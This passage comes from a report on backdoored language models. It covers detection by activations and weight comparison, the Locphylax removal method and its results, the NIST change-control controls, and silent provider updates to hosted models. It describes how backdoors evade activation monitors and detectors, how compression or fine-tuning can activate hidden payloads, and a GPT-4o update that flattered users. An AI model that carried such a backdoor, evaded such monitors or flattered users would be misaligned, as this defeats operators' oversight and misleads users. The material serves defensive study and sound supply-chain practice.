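Results like these depend on comparing prompts that contain the trigger with clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to activation-based detectors in general, since a defender who had such prompts would already know how to activate the backdoor. The method is more useful after someone has found a suspicious input and wants to know what it does inside the model.

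A defender might still be able to flag unusual activations without knowing the trigger, but some backdoors produce more unusual activations than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that triggered inputs formed separate clusters in the last layer of a model backdoored to add an extra word before its answer. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the trigger instead made the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests from activations could therefore miss the second backdoor.

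Hughes and colleagues tried a check that needs no prompts containing the trigger. Because their attack was meant to stop refusals, they measured the direction in each layer that separates refused requests from answered ones. The difference between clean and backdoored models was too small to use for detection. Attackers who know how a detector works can also train a backdoor to evade it.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

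Subtracting weights and comparing file hashes work best when the suspect model should be an exact copy of the original. For a fine-tuned model, the operator can give it and the original the same prompts and compare the answers, but like an ordinary test, this covers only the prompts tried. In the extreme case, the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, no efficient search without the key can find a prompt on which the two models differ.

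Comparing activations may help because inputs near the trigger can cause small internal differences even when the answers look normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored its 512 sampled texts by comparing the suspect model with a second model. The only text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, ranked second, between a meaningless number and a line of arithmetic. The question would not have activated the backdoor, so a human reader would still have to guess the trigger from it. Because the test had only one backdoor and one relevant text, it provides little evidence of how reliable the ranking is.

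All these methods except comparing answers need the model's weights or activations, which an operator normally can't get when a provider hosts the model.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting known ones

To use Locphylax, a removal method from Lin and colleagues, the defender needs the model's weights and some clean training data, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or payload.

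The defender first plants two new backdoors. In one example, an attacker had trained a model to put "Aha" before its verdict on a film review whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2024". The defenders trained the model to answer "What can I say" when the prompt contained either of two other phrases. This overwrote the attacker's payload, so the model also gave the new answer to "Current year 2024", a phrase the defenders had never used in training.

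This overwriting is incomplete by itself, so Lin and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples and on examples with the two known triggers. The second term pulls the last-layer hidden states for the two triggers towards each other, and $\alpha$ keeps the terms at a similar size. This is meant to create one large region of internal states that all lead to the same answer, including the states produced by the attacker's trigger.

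In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to give correct answers to inputs with the known triggers. This should also correct the model's answers to inputs with the unknown trigger, because that trigger now leads to the same region.

An experiment on attention heads, the components that let tokens draw on one another, supports this explanation. Before the defenders planted their own backdoors in a Qwen model, disabling a single head in layer 18 reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by about 40%. Afterward, the most sensitive heads were in layer 4, and disabling one reduced the trigger's success by about 94%. The defenders' backdoors also depended on these heads.

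The main tests used triggers made of one word, a phrase or a paragraph, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three kinds of trigger:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation from a cleaned copy | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
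| One defensive backdoor (PDB) | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Mixing in clean original weights, then fine-tuning | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax reduced attack success to an average of 4.41%, and accuracy on clean film reviews stayed within half a percentage point of the best competing method. It also reduced attack success to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors inserted by weight editing or by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

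Locphylax worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure, with the attack still succeeding 23% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The defenders' planted triggers are fixed strings, so a different kind of trigger may not end up in the same region of internal states. That test also used a different dataset, which may have contributed to the result. Lin and colleagues tested only text models, and the payload in the main tests was the harmless extra word.

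*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar idea to remove unknown backdoors from text-generating models. The method works through internal mechanisms that the unknown backdoors share with one the defender plants.

### What a lower attack success rate leaves out

When the payload is a fixed sentence, the attack success rate can fall because a repaired model no longer produces that exact sentence, even though its behavior has not returned to normal.

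Suppose the payload is one particular refusal, and a clean model would give good answers to 80 of 100 triggered prompts. After the repair, the model gives the exact refusal to 5 prompts, refuses another 55 in different words, and answers 40 well. The attack success rate has fallen from 100% to 5%, which looks like a nearly complete repair. A more informative measure compares the share of good answers on triggered prompts, $g_{\text{repaired}}$, with the share a clean model would give, $g_{\text{clean}}$:

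$$\text{remaining effect} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{repaired}}}{g_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{40}{80} = 50\%$$

The repair is only half done by this measure. Counting only exact matches also missed the garbled versions of "1337" that the backdoored Qwen2-VL wrote for some shop receipts instead of reading them.

The main figures for Locphylax show how often the payload appeared on triggered inputs and how accurate the model was on clean ones, but not how often it answered triggered inputs correctly. Lin and colleagues print examples of repaired models answering correctly. These are encouraging but don't show how often repaired models do so.

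A defence can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a pruning method called Antidote to a backdoored Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On one classification task, attack success fell by 55 percentage points, but accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%.

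### Defences outside their original setting

Li and colleagues divide attacks and defences by whether they take place before, during or after fine-tuning. They then tested five combinations of an attack with a defence designed for something else, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters:

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning | Antidote, which prunes weights after fine-tuning | Success fell from 84% to 44% on one model; no improvement on four |
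| The same backdoor | Safe LoRA, which adjusts the weights added by fine-tuning | Success fell by 8 to 26 points on four models; no change on one |
| The same backdoor | BEAT, which looks for triggers in incoming prompts | Caught at most 2% of triggered prompts when allowed 5% false alarms |
| Backdoor in downloaded add-on weights | Safe LoRA | Success fell by at most 4 points |
| EmbedX, a backdoor in the token embeddings | Three protective treatments applied before the attack | Success stayed between 98% and 100% |

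In one model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama without safety training, pruning raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 98% and the share of harmful requests answered without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

BEAT scored 99.6% in its original tests, on a scale where 50% is chance, but between 4% and 74% here. A score of 4% means the detector consistently rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. BEAT attaches a harmful request to each prompt and measures how the model's response to that request changes, so it depends on the model normally refusing such requests. Some of the models tested here had no safety training, while the original tests used larger models that did.

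Li and colleagues conclude that a defence built for one phase rarely works against attacks from another. Their results suggest that the backdoor's location in the model matters at least as much as the phase. Safe LoRA hardly worked against the backdoored add-on weights and removed the EmbedX backdoor in only one of six tests, although the survey puts the defence and both attacks in the same phase, after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA doesn't change the token embeddings, where EmbedX stores its trigger.

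The smaller differences in the table may be noise. In three of the survey's experiments, each with 50 harmful prompts, the same jailbreak backdoor succeeded 56%, 4% and 8% of the time on the same Qwen model before any defence. It is much clearer that the defences failed against EmbedX and the add-on weights, because those attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more both before and after the defence.

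## The operator's change control and models it downloads

Testing is one step in change control. The operator also records what it runs, decides who may change it, and checks where new parts come from, and any of these steps might catch a backdoor that the tests miss. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies generally follow. Six of them matter most for a new model:

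| Control | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| CM-2 | Keep an approved, written baseline of the system |
| CM-3 | Review each proposed change, then approve or reject it |
| CM-4 | Analyse the change's effects on security before making it |
| CM-5 | Limit who can make changes |
| SI-7 | Check software and data for unauthorised changes |
| SR-4 | Keep a record of where components came from |

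Suppose an insurer runs an open-weight language model with 8 billion weights on its own computers to read claims and recommend whether to pay them. The publisher releases a new version, and the insurer wants to download it, fine-tune it on 20,000 old claims and replace the current model with it. The new version has a backdoor that makes it recommend payment whenever a claim contains a certain phrase.

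### The baseline and the change request

NIST requires operators to review the baseline whenever they install or upgrade a component, so replacing the model falls under change control. The new baseline might list the model's name and release, the hash of each file, the versions of the supporting software and the test scores, and all of these can be correct even if the model has a backdoor.

For systems where a security failure could do moderate or high harm, an addition to CM-2 requires operators to keep earlier baselines so they can restore them. The insurer should keep the downloaded release as well as its own fine-tuned version, because the publisher may later withdraw the release and anyone investigating a suspected backdoor would need it.

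Under CM-3, a person or a board reviews the proposed change. The request should give the type of change, the reason for it, the planned tests and the possible effects on other components, according to *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing systems that use AI (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). The insurer's request covers the new model and 40 changed lines in the program that sends claims to it.

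A reviewer can read the 40 lines, ask why each one is there, and reject a line that sends claims to an unknown address. For the model, version-control software typically reports only that a large binary file has changed. Even if the reviewer printed the weights, reading them at one per second would take about 254 years, and a single weight has no meaning to compare with the stated reason for the change.

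Subtracting the old release's weights from the new one's doesn't help much either, because the publisher has trained the model further or retrained it from scratch, and nearly every weight may differ for legitimate reasons. The reviewer has only the publisher's description and the benchmark scores, neither of which would reveal the backdoor.

### Impact analysis and testing

In an impact analysis of an ordinary code change, the analyst can often concentrate on the parts of the program that use the changed lines. A new model can't be analysed this way because every recommendation depends on the new weights. The old model's test results therefore aren't reliable evidence about the new one, and the insurer has to repeat all its tests.

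NIST rates systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm a security failure could do, and expects more testing at higher levels. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, operators of moderate- and high-impact systems must test changes before finalising them, but only high-impact systems need software that blocks unapproved changes. According to the myctrl.tools listing, operators must do an impact analysis at every level, but they need a separate test environment, CM-4(1), only for high-impact systems.

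That last difference matters for backdoors because, in CM-4(1), NIST tells operators to look for harm from "flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice". An insurer with a moderate-impact system must still consider security and test the new model, but the explicit instruction to look for malice doesn't apply to it.

A separate environment is particularly useful against malware in the model's files. If loading the model starts a hidden program, the program runs on a test machine, where the insurer may see it trying to open a network connection. A backdoor in the weights doesn't start a program when the model loads, and the test claims will almost certainly lack the trigger, so the reviewer sees good accuracy on old claims and no suspicious activity.

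The tests also have to cover the file that the insurer deploys. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists the usual steps for adopting a downloaded model. It puts testing and optimisation in one step and mentions the tests first. If the insurer tests the fine-tuned model and then compresses it to save memory, it deploys a file it has never tested. As the attacks on quantized models showed, compression alone can activate a payload.

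### Who can change the model, and whether it has changed

CM-5 deals with access. For systems that hold AI models, Kressel and colleagues suggest that assessors ask whether the operator has a documented change process and enforces physical and logical limits on access. The insurer might let only two engineers replace the model and require each to approve the other's changes. In an outline of future guidance for AI systems, NIST (2026) also suggests giving training software its own account, with access only to the datasets and model files it needs.

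These limits make it harder for an insider to edit the weights or slip poisoned claims into the fine-tuning data, but an authorised engineer could still download a backdoored release in good faith. The access log would correctly record an approved person making an approved change.

SI-7 covers what happens after approval. The insurer records the hash of each approved file, recalculates it every time the model loads, and doesn't start the model if the hashes differ. This would detect an overnight replacement of the model, provided that the attacker couldn't also change the recorded hash. The check requires the model files, which an operator normally doesn't have when a provider hosts the model. It also can't detect a backdoor that was in the model when it was approved, because the hashes would still match.

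### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A publisher can list a hash $h = H(\text{file})$ beside each file it releases. The insurer hashes its download, and if the result equals $h$, it has the file that $h$ describes.

A hash doesn't show who published the file. Someone who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. A digital signature is harder to fake, because the publisher makes it with a secret key and the insurer checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. The insurer still needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher.

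A hash or signature verifies a model file against its source, but doesn't detect changes made before publication. Neither check involves running the model, so neither can show how it behaves. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued jointly with agencies including the US National Security Agency, makes a similar point about data and recommends the same checks for models.

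Which check helps depends on how the backdoor gets in. The last column is for a hash that the insurer calculates as soon as its own fine-tuning ends:

| How the backdoor gets in | Publisher's hash | Publisher's signature | Insurer's hash of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the publisher's training data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone takes over the publisher's account and uploads a new file | Misses it if the attacker replaces the hash too | Finds it if the attacker lacks the signing key | Misses it |
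| Someone alters the copy that the insurer downloads | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Someone poisons the old claims used for fine-tuning | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone replaces the fine-tuned model before deployment | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Poisoned data gets past all three because the backdoor is already in the model when anyone first calculates a hash.

SR-4 requires a fuller history, called provenance. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-4 Mappings* gives NIST's definition of provenance as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. An AI bill of materials can record much of this for a model. It lists what went into the model, such as the base model, the sources of training data and the supporting software. The Australian guidance recommends choosing models that come with an AI bill of materials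 and keeping it up to date.

A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find that a public dataset contains poisoned examples, the insurer can look up which of its models used that dataset. The list is much less likely to expose an unknown attack. The entry "public web text" would be accurate for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even if 250 of the documents were poisoned. Kressel and colleagues add that software bills of materials are not yet widely used, and doubt whether they help against attackers who compromise the process that produces the software.

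### Names whose contents can change

Model-sharing sites identify a repository by its owner's name and the model's name. A program that loads a model by name alone normally gets the newest version. The sample code in *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* loads models this way. If the insurer did the same, it could test one version on Monday and load another on Friday. Nothing in its own code would have changed, so nobody would have filed a change request.

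One of the attackers Düzgün found on Hugging Face made this kind of change, adding a malicious command to a model's chat template days after uploading the model. Anyone who read the template before then would not have seen the command.

The insurer can avoid such surprises by asking for a fixed revision. On sites that use the version-control system Git, this is a long identifier calculated from the repository's contents and history. It is safer than a label such as "v2", which the publisher can usually move to other files. A fixed revision covers only one repository, so if the model's settings make the software fetch code or a base model from somewhere else, the insurer has to ask for a fixed revision there too.

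Someone else can also gain control of a repository's name, and the name in the insurer's baseline would stay the same. The owner may sell the account or have it stolen. If the owner deletes the account and the site allows names to be reused, a stranger may be able to register the same name, and programs that still download the model by that name would then receive the stranger's files.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a 2024 attack on a published AI library in which people who installed the package also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. The attack involved ordinary malicious code rather than a model's weights, but people who download a model because they trust its name face the same danger if someone else can change the files published under that name.

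The same guidance recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the operator has verified, tested and approved. If the insurer also stores the model files there and loads the model only from that copy, later changes to the public repository can't affect the model it runs. However, the insurer can still add the backdoored release to the registry in the first place.

### Fine-tuning creates a file nobody has seen before

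Once the insurer has fine-tuned the release on its old claims, the file no longer matches the publisher's hash and signature. This mismatch is expected and is not evidence for or against an attack. No outside party has a trusted copy of the new file because the insurer has just created it.

The insurer can still compare the fine-tuned weights with the download. Let $\theta$ be the weights that a clean release would have had, $b$ the change that the backdoor made to them, and $f$ the change from fine-tuning. The comparison gives

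$$(\theta + b + f) - (\theta + b) = f$$

The backdoor cancels out because it is in both files. Finding $b$ would require the clean weights $\theta$, which the insurer doesn't have and which may never have existed. If an insider adds a change $e$ to the model after fine-tuning, the comparison gives $f + e$. A change concentrated in a few neurons might then stand out, as Zeng and colleagues suggest for Lazarus.

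The insurer could also repeat the fine-tuning to check the result. The Australian guidance describes reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can rebuild it and check that they get the same file. Publishers of large models seldom release everything needed, and few operators could afford the computation. But the insurer has everything it needs to repeat its own short training run, and if the second run produces the same hash, that is good evidence that nobody altered the first result.

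An exact match takes some care because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. An exact match would also reproduce any backdoor from the release or from poisoned claims, since both runs start from the same inputs.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists fine-tuning, pruning and compression among the ways to reduce the risk of a poisoned model. These methods weaken some backdoors, but others survive fine-tuning, and in attacks such as Dormant Backdoor, fine-tuning makes the trigger work. The insurer should therefore require separate approval and tests for fine-tuning, and should not count it as a repair without evidence that it removed a backdoor.

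### What SAFE-AI recommends

SAFE-AI was MITRE's attempt to apply SP 800-53 to AI before NIST had published its own guidance. Kressel and colleagues select 100 controls and match them to threats from ATLAS. They also divide each system into its environment, AI platform, AI models and AI data. Three of the threats concern the insurer's case directly:

| Threat | Controls assigned to the model itself | Risk that remains |
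|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Supply chain controls (SR-3) | Attacks may escape even vigilant monitoring and testing |
| Backdoor and malware insertion | Protection of stored data (SC-28), protection against malicious code (SI-3), monitoring (SI-4), integrity checks (SI-7) | Third-party software may hide ways in, and insiders remain a threat |
| Unvetted changes to a model | Seven supply chain controls, including provenance (SR-4), and a supply chain strategy (PM-30) | Someone may have compromised a trusted source without its knowledge |

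To counter model poisoning, the report also recommends controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance so the operator can spot deviations.

These sensible precautions would probably miss the insurer's backdoor. SC-28 and SI-7 protect a file after it arrives. SI-3 looks for malicious code, which the backdoored weights don't contain. For SI-4, Kressel and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with a human-labelled test set and investigating any deviations, but a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on such a test.

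The report is also inconsistent about change control. It calls change management "critically important for models" because the effects of a revised model may not be obvious. Yet its list applies CM-3, the control for reviewing changes, to the environment and the AI platform but not to AI models, and omits CM-4. The report partly addresses this elsewhere. Under SR-2, for example, assessors ask how the organisation reviews changes to externally developed models before they go into production.

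One of the more relevant questions for assessors to ask is how the operator watches for backdoors introduced during transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning. The suggested answer is "via [methods]", a blank for the operator to fill in. That is reasonable in a questionnaire meant for many organisations, but it leaves the problem unsolved because an assessor could accept the name of a malware scanner.

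### How far NIST's own guidance has come

NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. The January 2026 outline proposes an overview (NISTIR 8605) and four volumes. The first volume, 8605A, covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail. Later volumes cover generative AI, AI developers and agents.

The outline contains sample wording for several controls. For CM-2, NIST would have operators include "AI components and dynamic models" in the baseline, along with data pipelines and model configuration, but doesn't say whether they should record a hash of the weights. For CM-4, NIST warns that small configuration changes could greatly alter a model's behaviour and extends the impact analysis to machine-learning software and data pipelines. It also suggests scanning for vulnerabilities after any significant change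 to a model.

NIST lists CM-3, CM-4(1), CM-5, SI-7 and SR-4 as further candidates but gives no wording for them. The overlays assume a moderate-impact system, which doesn't otherwise need a separate test environment. Adding CM-4(1) would require operators who adopted the overlay to use one and to look for malice as well as faults.

The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the drafts of 8605 and 8605A to April to June 2026, with final versions of all volumes to follow in 2027. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, the page still had only the outline and a concept paper from August 2025.

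That update did change the project's name, from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the previous name. The insurer's language model would come under 8605B, the volume on generative AI, which NIST plans to release after 8605A.

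## Why provider-managed updates bypass the operator's process

Suppose the insurer stops running its own model and rents one from a provider. Its program sends each claim to the provider's API, the interface through which software uses a hosted model, and gets back a recommendation. Each request contains a model name, the insurer's prompt and a few settings. The insurer doesn't have the weights and can't hash them, so its baseline consists mostly of those items and its test scores.

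Change control starts when someone proposes or installs a change. An engineer had to fetch and install a file to replace the downloaded model, which gave the insurer a reason to file a change request. A provider can replace a hosted model without any action by the insurer, whose program sends the same request as before but gets responses from a different model.

The recommendation on day $t$ can be written as

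$$y_t = F(x, c, s_t)$$

where $x$ is the claim, $c$ is everything the insurer controls, and $s_t$ is the state of the provider's system that day. Change control compares today's $c$ with the one in the baseline. A provider-managed update changes only $s_t$, so the insurer will find no difference, however carefully it compares.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls an update silent if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date. Many provider-managed updates aren't silent, but even an announced update can bypass change control. If the provider announces an update and applies it the same day, the insurer may know about the change but won't have tested or approved it.

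### The layers behind a model's name

A request to a hosted model can pass through at least seven layers. The provider can change any of them while the insurer's request stays identical:

| Layer | What it does | What the provider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Translates the name into a particular version | Which version the name refers to |
| Routing | Sends the request to one of several groups of servers | Which servers answer, and how they are set up |
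| System prompt | Adds the provider's own instructions | The wording of those instructions |
| Weights | Determine what the model computes | Their values, through further training or replacement |
| Compression | Stores the weights with fewer digits | The number format |
| Serving software | Prepares the input and chooses each output token | The code, including bug fixes |
| Filters | Block or alter some requests and answers | What they block |

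Many of these changes are routine engineering. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers in February 2026 without changing its weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handles images and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records a larger fix on 25 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The company corrected a bug that had degraded image understanding in both models. It sensibly recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations, but the change was already in use. If the insurer had tested GPT-6 Sol on photographs of damaged cars on release day, its approval would have covered the version with the bug.

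Dardini and colleagues showed that compressing a model can activate a payload if the model was prepared for that purpose. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights in a format it doesn't disclose. A host that switched formats to save memory could unknowingly activate such a backdoor in an open-weight model, and its customers would have no reason to retest.

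### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a name that the provider may redirect to a newer version, while a snapshot name is meant to stay tied to one version. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. If the insurer had recorded only "deepseek-chat" in its baseline, the entry would have stayed correct throughout but would not have shown which model was in use.

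Providers make different promises about snapshots. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes them as a way to fix a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the part of the serving software that chooses each token) can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

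Anthropic's wording is the most useful to an operator because it separates the fixed layers from those that can change. The September fix changed GPT-6 Sol's results without changing the model's name, although OpenAI's wording could suggest that nothing noticeable will change.

The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is:

| Name | Status |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version |
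| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Snapshot, although it has no date |
| gpt-6-astra | The model's default snapshot, also without a date |
| chat-latest | OpenAI calls it a snapshot but regularly moves it to a newer model |
| gemini-flash-latest | Alias; Google gives two weeks' notice by email before moving it |

The undated name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an alias, but the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not, so an engineer who generalized from the earlier model would be wrong. OpenAI moved chat-latest to newer models in June, August and October 2026, while recommending other models for products already in use. An operator who follows that advice avoids those particular changes.

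Sometimes a developer can't tell whether the provider has changed a model. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a team that uses the model to classify short audio clips reported that its answers had become less consistent, though the team hadn't touched its settings since April. The team asked whether Google had replaced the model and whether there was a name that always refers to the same model. The post doesn't establish that Google changed anything, since the new clips may have been harder to classify.

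### Snapshots don't last

Providers eventually retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07, sixteen months after the date in its name.

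Providers handle the insurer's requests differently after that. Google Cloud typically returns an error for a retired model. The error interrupts the service, but it also forces someone to choose a replacement, and that choice can go through change control. Other companies redirect the requests to another model. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that in January Together AI began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The company had announced the switch publicly, but an operator that missed the announcement would have seen no error, and its program would have kept requesting the old model by name.

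Retirement also prevents the operator from going back to an earlier version. With a downloaded model, the insurer could keep the old files and restore them if the new version behaved badly. Once a provider shuts down a snapshot, the insurer can no longer run the model described in its baseline record unless the provider offers continued access, as OpenAI may do for some customers through dedicated capacity.

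### The evaluated model and the served model

An operator that relies on a provider's safety report instead of its own tests needs to know that the report describes the model answering its requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checked whether the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies shows this. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion, which required the documentation to identify the evaluated version, let API users see which version is serving them, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits earlier safety claims.

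The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems:

| Probe | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Redirection | Safety responses that steer the user elsewhere without refusing |
| Endpoints | Differences between services offering DeepSeek V3 |
| Language | Differences between languages within one deployment |
| Time | Repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to give the same answer each time |

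The probes showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers couldn't attribute the differences to a particular layer because no public information linked the deployed systems to specific evaluated versions. Only the probe over time bears directly on updates, since the language probe, for example, could show large differences even in a model that never changes.

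Abraham and Bucknall scored a separate sample of nine developers, which shows more precisely where the link breaks:

| Public information | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases refer to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report naming the exact API version tested | 1 of 9 |
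| A way for outsiders to match the served model to the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic is the only developer that names the exact version, though some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions.

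One researcher scored the providers, and the second checked the evidence afterwards. The scores also cover only what providers publish. A provider may know exactly which version it evaluated and serves without giving outsiders a way to check. Abraham and Bucknall argue that better links are feasible because Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. Customers can request the same hash later, but they must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes.

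*The name is not the model* describes an experiment in which a model's behavior varied widely under one name. In June 2026, a researcher sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, with instructions to be as helpful as possible. Each request went to the model by two routes at the same time, directly to Google and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. Eleven AI graders judged the answers. By their median rating, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

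The researcher then compared two routes inside OpenRouter that reported the same dated version. One complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. On a simpler measure, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days without a change in the reported version.

The experiment covered only one model name, and the researcher asked each of the later questions once, with settings that make answers vary. Between two early runs, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, although the overall rate stayed at 57%. The labels for the two inner routes came from OpenRouter, and the experiment can't show whether the weights differed. But the gap between the routes is too large to dismiss as random variation, so an operator wouldn't have learned much about one route from a safety test of the other.

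### How much an update can change

Users have worried about changes to hosted models since at least 2023, when many believed GPT-4 was getting worse. An OpenAI employee replied that the models in the API were static and didn't change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this assurance didn't cover ChatGPT, the company's consumer chatbot.

In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which they also report in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*. They attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked.

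Critics objected to the measures in an early version of the study. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that it had always been poor at recognising primes. The later figure of 84% comes from a test with both kinds of number and suggests that the March version did somewhat better than guessing. The critics' test left out composites with small factors, which may have made it harder.

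The programming result had a similar weakness. The researchers checked whether the output ran exactly as written, but not whether the code was correct. The June version added text around its code, so its output failed the check even when the code may have been correct.

This criticism matters less to an operator than to someone asking whether GPT-4 had become less capable. A program that expects bare code will break if the model starts adding explanations, however capable the model is. However, the study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time. It shows what can happen when an operator switches versions, or when the provider points an alias to the newer version, but it is not evidence that a snapshot changed under a fixed name.

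On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions (OpenAI, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. By then, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had had five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT therefore received both the update and its reversal within days, without approving either.

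xAI said that on 14 May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the company, the change circumvented its review process. Comparing the model's weights before and after would not have revealed the change, because it was in the prompt. The incident concerned the bot on X rather than the API on which operators build products, but it shows that a provider's change control can fail too.

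Neither incident involved a known backdoor. The altered behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, which is why people noticed it so quickly.

### How a backdoor could arrive

A backdoor could enter a hosted model at several points. An outsider could publish poisoned text and hope that the provider trains on it. Banerjee, who studies the integrity of AI systems, considers this hard to control, because the text has to get through the provider's filters and its effect has to survive later training. An insider who can reach the data for those later stages is more likely to succeed, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and because less training follows that might remove the backdoor. Someone who breaks into the systems that serve the model can replace the approved weights with a poisoned copy without touching the training data.

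Providers also train models on text that their other models have written. Banerjee cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though only if both had started from the same base model. A compromised model might likewise pass on an unwanted behaviour through data that looks harmless. But a preference for owls is much simpler than a rule with a trigger and a payload, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would transfer.

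Whether a snapshot helps depends on where the attacker makes the change:

| Attacker's route | What changes | Operator using an alias | Operator using a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
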